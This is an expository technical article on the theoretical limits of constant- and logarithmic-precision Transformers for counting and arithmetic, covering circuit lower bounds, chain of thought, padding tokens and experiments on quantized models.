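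One exclusion is unconditional but applies to a narrower class of circuits. Merrill and Sabharwal cite a 1999 theorem by Allender about the permanent of a matrix, which has the same formula as the determinant but with every minus sign replaced by a plus. TC0 circuits cannot compute the permanent if an extremely fast program must be able to describe them. The circuits that simulate logarithmic-precision Transformers satisfy a weaker condition, which lets the program that generates them use logarithmic memory, so the theorem does not apply to these Transformers.

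None of this rules out ordinary arithmetic, since even division is in TC0. Squaring a number $n$ times in a row, keeping only the remainder modulo some fixed number after each step, is probably outside TC0. Li and colleagues count this among the inherently serial problems, based on a standard assumption in cryptography that the squarings must be done one after another.

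## Written-out steps, padding tokens and more layers

With logarithmic precision, a Transformer can store a whole count in one number. A constant-precision Transformer can still count if it works in stages, either by writing intermediate results as text or by using more layers on longer inputs. Both methods let it compute functions outside AC0. Blank padding tokens do not, because they allow more parallel computation without adding sequential steps.

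### A short chain of thought changes nothing

A chain of thought is text that a model writes before its answer and then reads back. The model makes one pass through all its layers for each token it writes, so writing $T$ tokens first gives it $T+1$ passes to compute the answer.

If $T$ is at most proportional to $\log n$, a constant-precision Transformer still solves only problems in AC0, as Li and colleagues show in the same theorem that covers a single pass. The reason is that a circuit can try every possible text at once. With a vocabulary of $V$ tokens and $T = c\log_2 n$, the number of texts is

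$$V^T = n^{\,c \log_2 V},$$

which is polynomial in $n$. For each text, the circuit contains $T+1$ copies of the AC0 circuit for a single pass. One copy per token checks that the network would write that token after the ones before it, and the last copy produces the answer. The model always picks the highest-scoring token, so exactly one text passes every check, and an OR gate collects its answer. Ten tokens from a two-symbol vocabulary allow 1,024 texts. A hundred tokens allow more than $10^{30}$, so this method fails for longer chains.

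### One gate per token

Longer chains let a Transformer compute more. Theorem 3.3 of Li and colleagues covers any family of circuits with $T$ gates, where $T$ is polynomial in $n$ and each gate has at most two inputs. A Transformer with constant depth, constant precision and a width proportional to $\log n$ can compute the same function by writing about $T$ tokens, each of which is the output of one gate.

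The position vectors hold the wiring diagram. At each position, the vector contains the type of the next gate and the positions of its inputs. Attention copies the bits at those positions, the feed-forward stage applies the gate, and the model writes the result. Here is the parity of two 1s, computed as (a OR b) AND NOT (a AND b):

| Position | Token | Next gate, from the position vector | Next token |
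|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 (bit a) | none, since an input follows | |
| 2 | 1 (bit b) | position 1 OR position 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | position 1 AND position 2 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | NOT position 4 | 0 |
| 5 | 0 | position 3 AND position 5 | 0 |

Attention finds a position by comparing labels of about $\log n$ bits, and an ordinary inner product of that length would saturate. Alternating between addition and subtraction solves this, as it does for wide AND gates. The score returns to 0 after every matching bit and stays at the lowest representable value after a mismatch.

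The depth of the original circuit no longer matters, because the model feeds every written token back into its first layer. Conversely, a polynomial-size circuit can compute polynomially many passes one after another. Constant-precision Transformers with polynomially long chains therefore solve exactly the problems that have polynomial-size circuits, a class called P/poly. This class includes majority, long sums, products and every problem with a polynomial-time algorithm.

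### Writing out a running sum

A model can do arithmetic by writing out running totals instead of simulating a circuit gate by gate. To add the column of digits 7, 8, 5, 9, 6, it can write 07, 15, 20, 29, 35. Writing each total with its lowest digit first is easiest, because the new units digit depends only on the old one and the next digit in the column. If the new units digit is smaller than the digit just added, there was a carry, so 7 + 8 leaves a 5 and carries 1. A carry can move up through the higher digits in the same way, and each token depends on only a few earlier ones. The total can grow without limit while every number inside the network stays small, because each token holds only one digit of the total.

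A column of 1,000 digits adds up to at most 9,000, so each running total fits in four digits and all the totals together take at most 4,000 tokens. In general, the totals for $k$ digits take about $k \log_{10} k$ tokens. For $k$ numbers of $n$ digits, each total has up to about $n + \log_{10} k$ digits. The totals for a thousand ten-digit numbers therefore take up to about 13,000 tokens, not much more than the 10,000 digits of the input.

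*Efficiently Representing Algorithms with Chain-of-Thought Transformers* (Li, Svete et al., 2026) proves a general version of this count. The result covers programs for an idealised computer that reads, writes and adds $w$-bit words in single steps, where $w$ is proportional to the logarithm of the sum of the input length and the running time. A fixed-precision Transformer with hard attention and a width proportional to the square of that logarithm can run such a program with about $w$ tokens per instruction, or $w^2$ if the program also multiplies or divides. Any text that spells out every word needs at least $w$ tokens per word, so the method is optimal for programs without multiplication or division. Earlier constructions imitated a Turing machine, which has to move step by step to the place it needs to read, and this could square the number of steps.

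A chain can be shorter if it leaves out the totals. A full adder is a small circuit that turns three bits of the same place value into two bits with the same total value, as in carry-save addition. Counting the 1s among $k$ bits takes fewer than $k$ full adders of nine gates each, plus a few gates for leftover pairs. At one gate per token, that is about $9k$ tokens, which grows more slowly than $k \log k$.

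### How many steps arithmetic needs

Amiri, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers*, prove that a chain for parity must have a length at least proportional to the number of input bits $N$. Their networks have a fixed number of layers and heads, and each head copies from a single position. The proof uses restrictions, like the one for circuits:

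1. Fix a share of the input bits so that every number the network computes from the input depends on at most a constant number of the remaining bits.
2. Fix a constant number of further bits for each token of the chain, which makes the whole chain constant.
3. If the chain is much shorter than the input, some bits are still free, yet the answer no longer changes. Parity depends on every free bit, so the answer is wrong for some inputs.

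The same bound holds for the middle bit of the product of two $N$-bit numbers. A chain of about $N \log N$ tokens, based on the fast Fourier transform, can compute the whole product, while the school method takes roughly $N^2$ tokens. In the same paper's training experiments on parity with up to 500 bits, models still succeeded when the chain contained only every second or third running parity, but not when it was much sparser.

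Baliga and Kim (2026), in *The Scratchpad Complexity of Autoregressive Multiplication with Hard Attention*, extend the lower bound to writing out the whole product of two random numbers. For one layer with one head, $N$ above 8,192 and a context of at most $5N$ tokens, a chain of up to $N/4096$ tokens gives the correct product with probability at most $2^{-N/2048}$. They also found an error in a lemma that Amiri and colleagues had used to derive a claim about full products. The theorem on the middle bit has a separate proof and still holds. If the vocabulary can grow with $N$, a chain of length proportional to $N$ is enough. With a fixed vocabulary, the best known chain is longer than the lower bound by a factor of $\log N$.

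These bounds do not automatically apply to softmax attention, where one head can read the entire input. Baliga and Kim give a network that multiplies with only about $N/\log\log N$ extra tokens, using rounded softmax attention and logarithmic precision.

The linear bound for parity also fails at constant precision, but only slightly. Li and colleagues show that, with polynomial width, $T$ tokens give a Transformer the same power as $T+1$ gates, each of which can compute any function in AC0. AC0 circuits can compute the parity of $(\log n)^k$ bits for any fixed $k$, so one token can handle a block of that size, and $n/(\log n)^k$ tokens are enough for $n$ bits.

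Håstad's correlation bound shows that much shorter chains are impossible. For any given text, an AC0 circuit can check whether the network would write exactly that text, including the answer. Each such check has a correlation of at most $2^{-\Omega(n/(\log n)^c)}$ with parity, where $c$ depends on the number of layers and bits. The network's answer is a signed sum of these checks over all $V^{T+1}$ texts. If it always equals parity, the correlations must be able to add up to 1:

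$$V^{\,T+1} \cdot 2^{-\Omega(n/(\log n)^c)} \;\ge\; 1, \qquad\text{so}\qquad T \;\ge\; \Omega\!\left(\frac{n}{(\log n)^c}\right).$$

The last digit of a long sum in base 10 gives the parity of its addends, so a Transformer needs a chain of at least this length before it writes that digit. The same is true of the middle bit of a product, because with evenly spaced factors that bit equals the parity of about $N/\log N$ bits. For a full product, the factors with uneven gaps give a weaker bound of roughly the cube root of $N$.

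### Padding adds room but no steps

Padding tokens, also called pause or filler tokens, are blank symbols such as dots placed after the input. The network processes them together with the input in a single pass. London and Kanade proved that constant-precision Transformers with polynomially many padding tokens and width proportional to $\log n$ can solve exactly the problems in AC0.

The construction assigns a padding token to every gate of an AC0 circuit and to every wire between gates. One layer copies each gate's inputs to the wire tokens, and the next combines them at the gate token, so two layers evaluate one level of the circuit. In the chain of thought with one gate per token, the model instead writes each result before the next pass begins. The padding tokens' starting content is fixed in advance, and information can still pass through only $L$ layers.

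More padding cannot always make up for too few layers. London and Kanade prove that for every fixed depth, there is a larger one at which padded Transformers solve more problems. To compute a majority vote at fixed depth, a Transformer would need the number of padding tokens to grow at least as fast as $2^{n^\varepsilon}$ for some positive $\varepsilon$. Without padding, its width would have to grow that fast. Amiri and colleagues prove that hard-attention models cannot compute parity with polynomially many padding dots, but can with exponentially many.

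Replacing a written chain with dots therefore removes its benefit. According to *Ceiling of a Task*, a constant-precision Transformer whose chain has been swapped for any text that an AC0 circuit could produce from the question alone gets the parity of $n$ random bits right with a probability of at most

$$\tfrac12 + 2^{-n/\mathrm{polylog}(n)},$$

where $\mathrm{polylog}(n)$ is some fixed power of $\log n$. This holds however the model was trained.

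Experiments on dots and parity have had mixed results. London and Kanade found that two-layer Transformers learned parity with pause tokens but apparently could not without them. Amiri and colleagues found that dots helped much less than written parities, even when there were many more dots than input bits. Success at particular lengths is consistent with the AC0 bound, which implies failure only once inputs are long enough.

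### More layers for longer inputs

If the number of layers grows with the input, a network can add in rounds. Each round uses a fixed number of layers to perform carry-save addition, which turns every three numbers into two. This reduces a million one-bit numbers to two in 33 rounds, and for $n$ bits the number of rounds is proportional to $\log n$. The network can then add the last two numbers with the carry formula and compare the total with $n/2$.

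Adding the numbers in larger groups takes fewer rounds. AC0 circuits can add about $\log n$ numbers at once, which is about 20 when $n$ is a million. A fixed number of layers can therefore reduce every group of 20 numbers to one, so a million numbers take five rounds, though the lookup tables have about a million rows. The depth then grows in proportion to $\log n/\log\log n$. No constant-precision network of polynomial width can add the numbers with depth that grows more slowly, because its circuit would be shallower than Håstad's bound allows.

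One way to get more depth is looping, in which the network applies the same block of layers repeatedly. *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity* determines exactly what looped Transformers can compute with polynomial padding if a program with logarithmic memory can generate them. AC$^d$ and TC$^d$ are the versions of AC0 and TC0 that allow a depth proportional to $(\log n)^d$. For every $d \ge 1$:

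| Precision | Number of loops | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| constant, with width proportional to $\log n$ | proportional to $(\log n)^d$ | exactly AC$^d$ |
| logarithmic, with constant width | proportional to $(\log n)^d$ | exactly TC$^d$ |

Merrill and Sabharwal had proved the logarithmic case in 2025 for attention that averages over the highest-scoring positions. The later paper extends it to softmax and adds the constant-precision case. In the construction for that case, the network receives a circuit as text and, in each loop, evaluates the gates whose inputs are ready. The same classes describe networks with separate weights in every layer if a program with logarithmic memory can generate those weights too.

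AC$^1$ contains all of TC$^0$, so with about $\log n$ loops, constant-precision Transformers can add long lists of numbers, multiply and divide. They can also determine whether a path connects two points in a graph and compose long lists of permutations of five objects. Fixed-depth networks with logarithmic precision probably cannot do either. More generally, TC$^d$ lies inside AC$^{d+1}$, so another factor of $\log n$ in depth more than makes up for constant precision.

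### Low precision with summaries

Theorem 3.3 uses different position vectors for every problem, so the number of parameters grows with the length of the chain. At ICML 2026, Brösamle and Eckstein presented a softmax construction that needs far fewer parameters. It simulates $t$ steps of a Turing machine by writing a number of tokens proportional to $t$ plus the input length. Its depth and width are proportional to the logarithm of the maximum number of steps, and its number of parameters is proportional to the cube of that logarithm.

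Before rounding, all activations in the construction are −1, 0 or 1. After each attention step, an extra feed-forward stage moves any value within 1/4 of one of these numbers back to that number, which removes errors from softmax and rounding. The network finds what the machine last wrote in a memory cell by binary search over earlier positions, using one layer per bit of the position. Whenever several positions tie for the highest score, they all carry the same value, so the network never has to count by averaging. The same methods recognise any regular language, including parity, at logarithmic depth without a chain of thought.

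A second version uses summarized chain of thought. The model writes a segment of text, ends it with a summary of the machine's memory, and continues from the summary alone. The network's depth and width depend on how much memory the computation uses rather than on how long it runs, and each segment is only about as long as the memory. A program that runs for millions of steps but uses little memory therefore needs only a small network and a short context.

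Brösamle and Eckstein tested both versions by training small Transformers to imitate a depth-first search on hard Sudokus. With summaries, a width of 512 and six layers were enough. With an ordinary chain, a model of the same size trained on puzzles that took up to 16,384 tokens did badly even at much shorter lengths. Increasing the number of layers from six to eight fixed this, while replacing bfloat16 activations with float32 made almost no difference. A larger 12-layer model with summaries, trained only on puzzles of up to 4,096 tokens, solved 99.96% of 10,000 test puzzles. It also solved 92 of the 100 hardest, which took between one and nine million tokens.

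The comparison suggests that depth matters more than precision for this task, but it doesn't cleanly isolate either factor. The two extra layers also added parameters. Processors normally add the products of bfloat16 numbers in float32 during mixed-precision training, so the long sums may have had similar precision in both runs.

### Calculators and code

A model can also leave the arithmetic to another program. Amiri and colleagues mention such tool use as a possible way to avoid long chains. To add a list with a calculator, the model copies the numbers into a request, the calculator adds them exactly, and the model copies the total into its answer. To copy each token, the network only has to find the right position and repeat what is there. This requires no counting, and AC0 circuits can do it.

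A single request is also enough to compute a majority vote, because majority reduces to addition. The request is about as long as the input, but an AC0 circuit could produce all of it at once, so writing it requires no counting. If the numbers are already in a file, the model can write a one-line program to add them, and the request stays short however long the list is.

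## What the theorem says at real sizes

The theorem on constant precision applies when inputs grow without limit while the numbers of layers and bits stay fixed, but a deployed model has a maximum input length. Llama 3.1 8B, which Feng and colleagues used in some of their tests, has 32 layers, a width of 4,096 and a window of about 128,000 tokens. Only finitely many inputs fit into that window, so one lookup table could answer them all, and a statement about AC0 cannot rule out such a table. To learn anything about such a model, we have to put numbers into the lower bound behind the theorem.

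### The bound at 100,000 bits

For $n = 100{,}000$, the constants in Håstad's original bound combine neatly. A circuit of depth $d$ that computes parity needs

$$\text{size} \;>\; 2^{\,10^{(5-d)/(d-1)}} .$$

The table compares this bound with the sizes of circuits that compute parity by splitting the input bits into equal blocks. The last column gives the input length at which the bound first exceeds one gate per input bit.

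| Circuit depth | Lower bound at 100,000 bits | Gates that are enough | Bound exceeds $n$ gates from |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1,024 | about $10^{98}$ | 340,000 bits |
| 5 | 2 | 1.5 billion | $2 \times 10^{11}$ bits |
| 10 | 1.2 | 530,000 | $5 \times 10^{27}$ bits |
| 100 | 1.1 | 400,000 | $10^{410}$ bits |

From depth 5 onwards the bound rules out nothing. At depth 100, $n^{1/99}$ is only 1.12, so the constant in front of it makes little difference. The larger constant in *Separating Circuits* raises the bound to about 3 billion gates at depth 3, but only to 3.4 at depth 5. The computer-checked version in *Formalizing PARITY Circuit Lower Bounds in Lean* has explicit constants throughout. Even at depth 3, its formula gives only one gate for 100,000 bits and takes about 33 million bits to reach two. All three bounds hold only above some minimum input length. For Håstad's bound, this minimum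 grows exponentially with depth, so at depth 100 that bound may not apply to 100,000 bits.

The theorem's weakness at depth 3 is its constants, which mathematicians have greatly improved. Håstad, Jukna and Pudlák proved in 1993 that depth-3 circuits for majority need $2^{0.849\sqrt{n}}$ gates, which is more than $10^{80}$ for 100,000 bits. *The Exact Complexity of Majority in Depth-Three Circuits with Bottom Fan-in Three* (2026) poses finding the best constant as an open problem.

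At depth 10, by contrast, no better proof could help, because parity is easy there. Nine levels of four-bit parities cover up to 262,144 bits. If we write the levels alternately as ORs of ANDs and ANDs of ORs, neighbouring levels merge, giving a depth-10 circuit with about 530,000 gates.

### How deep a majority circuit has to be

The size $2^{n^{1/(d-1)}}$ falls to about $n$ when $n^{1/(d-1)}$ equals $\log n$, or when

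$$d - 1 = \frac{\log n}{\log\log n} .$$

For n = 100,000 bits, the ratio log n / log log n (in base 2) is 16.6 / 4.05, or about 4. Lecomte, Ramakrishnan and Tan (2022) note in *The composition complexity of majority* that Håstad's bound exceeds every polynomial only for depths that grow more slowly than this ratio.

At each fixed depth $d$, majority has circuits of size $2^{O(n^{1/(d-1)})}$, which matches Håstad's bound up to a constant in the exponent. The best circuits known earlier had an extra logarithmic factor in the exponent, so for a long time majority looked harder than parity. *Optimal Shallow Circuits for Majority* (Lecomte and Ramakrishnan, 2026) removed that factor with a construction that the AI model GPT-6 Astra found.

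The construction splits the row into $k$ blocks, adds a fixed number to the count of 1s in each block, and checks that the results all differ modulo $k$. Suppose three blocks contain 2, 0 and 2 ones, and the added numbers are 0, 0 and 2. The results are 2, 0 and 4, which leave remainders 2, 0 and 1 modulo 3. Since the remainders all differ, they must add up to 0 + 1 + 2, which is 0 modulo 3. Subtracting the 2 that we added gives a total count of 1 modulo 3, which matches the true total of 4. The check compares only two blocks at a time, so it needs few gates. A circuit that tries enough choices of added numbers will find one that works, whatever the row, and a few different values of $k$ determine the count exactly.

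The hidden constants may depend on the depth, so we can't use this theorem to calculate the number of gates for 100,000 bits. We can count the gates in a cruder circuit, which repeatedly takes seven bits of the same place value and writes their count in three bits, using tables with 128 rows. Twelve rounds reduce 100,000 bits to two numbers, and the carry formula then gives the result of the vote. If we merge levels as before, the whole circuit has about 20 levels and 10 million gates.

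The circuits that simulate Transformers are far deeper than that. With int8, each of the seven successive sums in a layer takes roughly a thousand levels of gates, so 32 layers take more than 200,000. At that depth, Håstad's bound doesn't exceed one gate per input bit until the input length is a number with more than a million digits.

The proof therefore leaves open whether Llama 3.1 8B can take a majority vote over its whole window. The circuit that imitates the network may be able to do much that the network cannot, so showing that the model can take this vote requires a construction, such as the attention head with a float32 accumulator, which counts correctly up to 16,777,216 tokens.

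### Are 16 bits constant or logarithmic?

Feng and colleagues count int4, int8 and FP8 as constant precision and float32 as logarithmic, but the role of bfloat16 varies across their experiments. They use it as the low-precision case, compared with standard float32, when they train small models from scratch, and as the standard case, compared with low-precision int4, when they test Llama 3.1 8B.

Li and colleagues also treat 16-bit precision as constant in one place and logarithmic in another. They introduce constant precision as a model of the 16- and 32-bit numbers that people use in practice. They then train Transformers in float16 to add numbers modulo 2 and modulo 7, a task outside AC0, and some of the models learn it well without a chain of thought. They explain that this does not contradict their theorem because the sequences were not long enough and float16 "is like log-precision".

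A single model can reasonably be described as having either constant or logarithmic precision, because it has just one number of bits and one maximum length. If the maximum length is 128,000 tokens, 32 bits is a constant and also 1.9 times the base-2 logarithm of that length. By the same arithmetic, even 4 bits is about a quarter of the logarithm, so any format could be called logarithmic.

A more informative test is whether a running total can hold a count as large as the input. Counting 128,000 tokens takes about 17 bits, and counting a million, the context window of several current models, takes 20. A float32 running total has 24 significant bits, so it still behaves like logarithmic precision at these lengths. A float16 total has 11, which is enough for about 2,000 tokens. A bfloat16 total has 8, enough for a few paragraphs, and an E4M3 total has 4, enough for a sentence.

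Li and colleagues apply this reasoning to Llama 2, which ran in bfloat16 with a window of 4,096 tokens. Since bfloat16 has no number between 256 and 258, they conclude that the model cannot spread its attention evenly over 257 tokens. They add that good performance on natural language may not require attention to be spread evenly. The conclusion holds if the running totals are also kept in bfloat16, but processors normally use wider accumulators.

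Whether a model counts as constant-precision or logarithmic-precision therefore depends more on its accumulator than on the format in its name. A model with 4-bit weights and 32-bit totals counts as logarithmic-precision when it sums over tokens. If it then stores a total in bfloat16, rounding preserves the sign, which is all a majority vote needs, but changes 1,001 to 1,000. To keep the exact value, the network has to spread it over several coordinates.

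### How much to read into the theorem

Some authors apply the theorem to current products. Feng and colleagues write that int4 and FP8 impose fundamental constraints and that low-precision models are likely to fail on tasks that need accurate calculation. Yuan and colleagues conclude that Transformers provably cannot represent many essential functions "under realistic settings", by which they mean finite precision, constant depth and no chain of thought.

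The theorem holds for any weights, so more training data or fine-tuning can't get around it. If a chip kept all its running totals in 8 bits, the trouble would start early, since a running total of 1s in E4M3 stalls at 16. Extra width and layers could make up for this at first, but no polynomial amount of width would be enough as the problem grows.

Yuan and colleagues also cite benchmark scores of 23.44% for Gemini 3 Pro on the MathArena Apex problems and 29.2% for GPT 5.2 Pro on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems. These scores are weaker support because models work on such problems by writing long chains of thought, which the AC0 bound does not cover. They also predate newer models such as GPT-6 Astra.

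More modestly, the theorem can be read as a guide to which resource runs out as lists grow. An exact count needs one more bit each time the list doubles in length. An engineer who wants a model to handle longer sums should therefore widen the accumulator, add layers or let the model write out its steps, rather than widen the vectors, which fails in the long run. The theorem describes rates of growth, so it does not give the length at which any of these changes becomes necessary.

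Long before that length, a model may fail for reasons unrelated to the number of bits, such as how it was trained. Yuan and colleagues point out that networks learn smooth functions, while a carry changes abruptly when the sum of two digits reaches ten. A model can be right on average and still fail badly on inputs close to such a jump. They also describe 2023 experiments by Lee and colleagues, in which Transformers could not add numbers with more digits than their training examples had, whatever the researchers changed about the data, formatting or optimisation.

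How a model handles digits also affects its arithmetic. Feng and colleagues list earlier work that improved arithmetic by reversing the digits or marking their positions better. These methods don't change the numerical precision, so where they raise accuracy, the network could already represent a better solution that training had failed to find.

### What a quantitative theorem would have to state

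To bound a deployed model, a theorem would have to show that a network with $L$ layers, width $d$ and $p$-bit running totals gives a wrong answer for some list of a specified length. Ideally it would also give the share of lists for which the answer is wrong. Combining the AC0 simulation with Håstad's bound gives a statement of this form, but for int8 and 32 layers the specified length is a number with more than a million digits.

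In the closest result from 2025 or 2026, Chakrabarti and colleagues prove that a single bit of precision can determine whether a one-layer network can compare two strings. They describe precision as a technicality in earlier one-layer results, which require the product of heads, width and bits to exceed some function of the input length.

The proof method also works for adding two numbers if the network adds its terms from left to right. One person again holds the first number and sends the partial sums of its terms to a second person, who holds the other number. With $H$ heads, values of width $d_v$ and $p$-bit partial sums, the message has $H(d_v + 1)p$ bits.

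The message must be different for every first number. If $a$ and $a'$, with $a < a'$, produced the same message, the second person could hold the number that brings $a$ to exactly 999…9. Adding that number to $a'$ would give a sum with one more digit, starting with 1 instead of 9, but the network would produce the same output for both sums.

One layer with the dimensions of Llama 3.1 8B has 32 heads with values of width 128. With 32-bit totals, the message has 132,096 bits, and an $m$-digit number needs about $3.32m$ bits. A network with only this layer therefore cannot correctly add every pair of numbers longer than about 40,000 digits. Two numbers of that length would fit easily in the model's context window at three digits per token. But the limit on addition applies to one layer, and the actual model has 32.

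The same method gives only a very weak bound for majority. The first person only has to send the number of 1s in the first half of the row, which has just $n/2 + 1$ possible values. A single head with one-dimensional values and 8-bit totals sends 16 bits, so the argument rules out computing majority only for rows of more than about 131,000 bits. With Llama's dimensions, that threshold rises to about $2^{132{,}097}$ bits. Counting is hard for AC0 circuits even though the count is short, and this method doesn't capture that difficulty because it measures only message length.

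Chakrabarti and colleagues know of only one unconditional lower bound for Transformers with several layers. Chen and colleagues proved it in 2025 for decoders. It does not concern sums or products, and nobody appears to have proved a usable bound for those since.

Better circuit bounds alone would not establish useful limits on Transformers of real size. A circuit with 20 levels and 10 million gates can take a majority vote over 100,000 bits, and converting even one Transformer layer produces a deeper circuit than that. A useful theorem would have to analyze the Transformer directly and use properties that a general circuit of the same depth lacks, such as running totals that can only move in order and stop changing after a known number of steps.

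## Experiments on arithmetic at low precision

No theorem gives a useful limit for networks of real size, so we need experiments to measure how much low precision harms their arithmetic. Models make more mistakes when they train or run with fewer bits. However, the published tests use short products and sums of only a few numbers, which the AC0 bound does not rule out, and most keep running totals at full precision. The mistakes therefore probably have other causes, and several studies from 2025 and 2026 suggest what they are.

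### Small models trained from scratch

Feng and colleagues trained Transformers with 3 or 5 layers, four attention heads and a width of 256, in either float32 or bfloat16. Each training run used 51.2 million randomly generated problems, and each test used 50,000 more. An answer counted as correct only if every digit was right. They repeated each run with three random seeds and kept the best result. For sums of two numbers, the accuracies in percent were:

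| Base and format | 8 digits | 16 digits | 24 digits | 32 digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base 2, float32 | 99.8 | 99.3 | 98.9 | 99.3 |
| Base 2, bfloat16 | 99.6 | 98.4 | 96.3 | 95.9 |
| Base 10, float32 | 99.4 | 99.2 | 99.2 | 99.2 |
| Base 10, bfloat16 | 99.0 | 98.1 | 97.4 | 94.1 |

The gap was wider for longer sums and for products. With three binary numbers, float32 stayed nearly perfect, while bfloat16 accuracy fell sharply between 7 and 10 digits. With two binary factors, bfloat16 accuracy fell sharply at 13 digits. In base 10, the three-layer bfloat16 models already did markedly worse on three-digit factors, and the five-layer ones on four-digit factors. (For three decimal numbers, the description of the experiment gives lengths of up to 4 digits but the results give lengths of up to 10, so the drop there is hard to place.)

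These tasks are too small to support the theorems, although Feng and colleagues take the results as support. AC0 circuits can add three numbers of any length because the number of addends is fixed. Longer factors make multiplication harder in the theorem's sense, because each extra digit adds another shifted copy. But with 13-digit binary factors, a column contains at most 13 bits, and bfloat16 can represent every whole number up to 256. The inputs are also short. Three 11-digit numbers with their plus and equals signs take 36 tokens, so a running total of 1s over the input would not stall even if the processor kept it in bfloat16.

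The results for adding two numbers suggest another cause of the errors. Constant-precision Transformers can do this task at every length, but at 32 decimal digits the bfloat16 model got 5.9% of answers wrong, compared with 0.8% for the float32 model.

Training in bfloat16 may be part of the reason. The optimizer, AdamW, changes each weight by at most roughly the learning rate at each step, and the learning rate here peaked at 0.001. Between 0.5 and 1, neighbouring bfloat16 numbers are 1/256 apart, so a change of 0.001 is less than half a gap and is lost to rounding. Once the learning rate has fallen to 0.0001, weights above about 0.03 stop changing. Many training programs avoid this by keeping a float32 copy of the weights, but the published settings list only the format, bfloat16. Rounding the finished float32 networks to bfloat16 and retesting them would help to separate the effect of training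 in bfloat16 from the effect of calculating in it. If they still calculated correctly, bfloat16 would be precise enough to represent a solution, and the bfloat16 training must have failed to find one.

The amount of training data may also matter. There are about 17 million pairs of 12-digit binary factors, and 51.2 million random examples cover about 95% of them. The same number of examples covers only about half of the 67 million pairs of 13-digit factors, so the sharp drop at 13 digits coincides with a fall in coverage. Coverage can't be the whole explanation, though, because the three-layer bfloat16 models had trouble with three-digit decimal factors, of which there are only a million pairs.

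### Llama with 4-bit weights

Feng and colleagues also tested Llama 3.1 8B on decimal sums of two, three and five numbers and on products of up to five digits, with 1,000 problems per task. The prompt gave a few solved examples and told the model to answer without intermediate steps. They compared the original bfloat16 model with a version compressed to 4 bits by the AWQ method. They also fine-tuned the model on 60,000 arithmetic problems, once in bfloat16 and once with QLoRA, which fine-tunes a model whose main weights are stored in 4 bits.

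The 4-bit versions were less accurate on every task. On sums of three numbers, the accuracy gap reached nearly 20 percentage points as the numbers got longer. In some cases, even the fine-tuned 4-bit model did no better than the bfloat16 model without fine-tuning.

These comparisons change only the stored weights. *AWQ* (2023) describes a scheme with 4-bit weights and 16-bit activations, and the processor does the arithmetic in 16-bit formats. QLoRA likewise expands its 4-bit weights to 16 bits before multiplying. The compressed Llama could therefore keep running totals as large as the original could. London and Kanade showed that constant-precision weights do not confine a Transformer to AC0 if its activations have logarithmic precision. The experiment measures how much accuracy a trained model loses when we round its weights, not how lower-precision arithmetic affects it.

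Feng and colleagues also tested GPT-4o on the same tasks for reference. Its accuracy on sums of three numbers fell from 98.9% at five digits to 69.2% at seven and 38.5% at nine. On sums of five five-digit numbers, its accuracy was 86.8%. Accuracy fell more with longer numbers than with additional ones, although the theorem does not imply any difficulty in adding three long numbers.

### Quantized models on mathematics problems

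Larger studies of quantization, the conversion of a trained model to fewer bits, mostly use word problems and competition mathematics. The models in these studies usually write out their reasoning, so the AC0 bound for a single pass does not apply. The tests measure how much rounding errors disrupt a long calculation in practice.

*Quantization Hurts Reasoning?* (Liu, Sun et al., 2025) compares several bit widths on reasoning models with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. The table gives accuracies in percent for a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1. AIME is a hard American mathematics competition for school students, and GSM8K is a set of primary-school word problems. The cache holds the keys and values of earlier tokens.

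| Bits for weights / activations / cache | Method | AIME, 120 problems | MATH-500 | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 / 16 / 16 | bfloat16 | 61.7 | 96.4 | 94.4 |
| 8 / 8 / 8 | FlatQuant | 62.5 | 95.6 | 94.2 |
| 4 / 16 / 16 | AWQ | 61.7 | 96.2 | 94.2 |
| 4 / 4 / 4 | FlatQuant | 57.5 | 95.0 | 94.4 |
| 4 / 4 / 4 | MXFP4 | 35.8 | 93.2 | 93.3 |

Rounding everything to 8 bits made no clear difference, and neither did rounding only the weights to 4 bits. Rounding the activations to 4 bits as well led to five fewer correct answers on AIME problems with one method and 31 fewer with the other. FlatQuant transforms the numbers before rounding them, while MXFP4 only gives each block of numbers a common scale. Both use 4 bits, so the number of bits alone cannot explain the difference in their results.

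Low precision lowered scores more for smaller models. With 4 bits throughout, the average over five benchmarks fell by more than 10 points for the models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, even with the best method. With 3-bit weights, it fell by over 10 points for the 1.5-billion-parameter model and by about 3 for the 32-billion-parameter model.

Results from 2026 are similar. In *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of open models, the 32-billion-parameter model averaged 89.6% in FP8 and 89.5% in bfloat16. In NVFP4, that model lost 1.1 points and the 375-billion-parameter model lost 0.6. The 7-billion-parameter model lost 1.2 points even in FP8, mostly on AIME and a programming test. *Sable* (2026) simulated 8-bit formats on Qwen2.5-32B. On GSM8K, the model lost 0.2 points in FP8 and 0.4 in INT8, or about three and five of the 1,319 problems.

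Low precision may harm calculation more than factual knowledge. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) converted Llama 3.1 8B to the 4-bit format NVFP4 and measured a loss of 3.8 points on GSM8K but only 1.3 on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. The result covers a single model and 200 questions per test, and the paper warns against generalizing from it. Below 4 bits, small models lose a lot of accuracy. In *ThinkBit* (2026), a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model fell from 91.2% to 73.0% on MATH-500 and from 41.4% to 12.3% on AIME when its weights took at most 2.6 bits each, even with the best of the methods compared.

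Better training can recover much of the loss without adding bits. In *ReQAT* (2026), a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model with 4-bit MXFP4 weights scored at most 57.7% on AIME when it was fine-tuned in bfloat16 and then rounded, and up to 68.0% when it was fine-tuned with the rounding in place. The best fine-tuned bfloat16 model scored 65.5%. *Dissecting Outlier Dynamics in LLM NVFP4 Pretraining* (2026) found that Qwen3-8B fine-tuned in NVFP4, with 4-bit weights and activations, matched bfloat16 on AIME. *Unveiling the Potential of Quantization with MXFP4* (2026) used better scaling to reduce the average gap between MXFP4 and NVFP4 from 10% to under 1%. The AC0 theorem holds for every choice of weights, so it cannot explain a loss that disappears after retraining in the same format.

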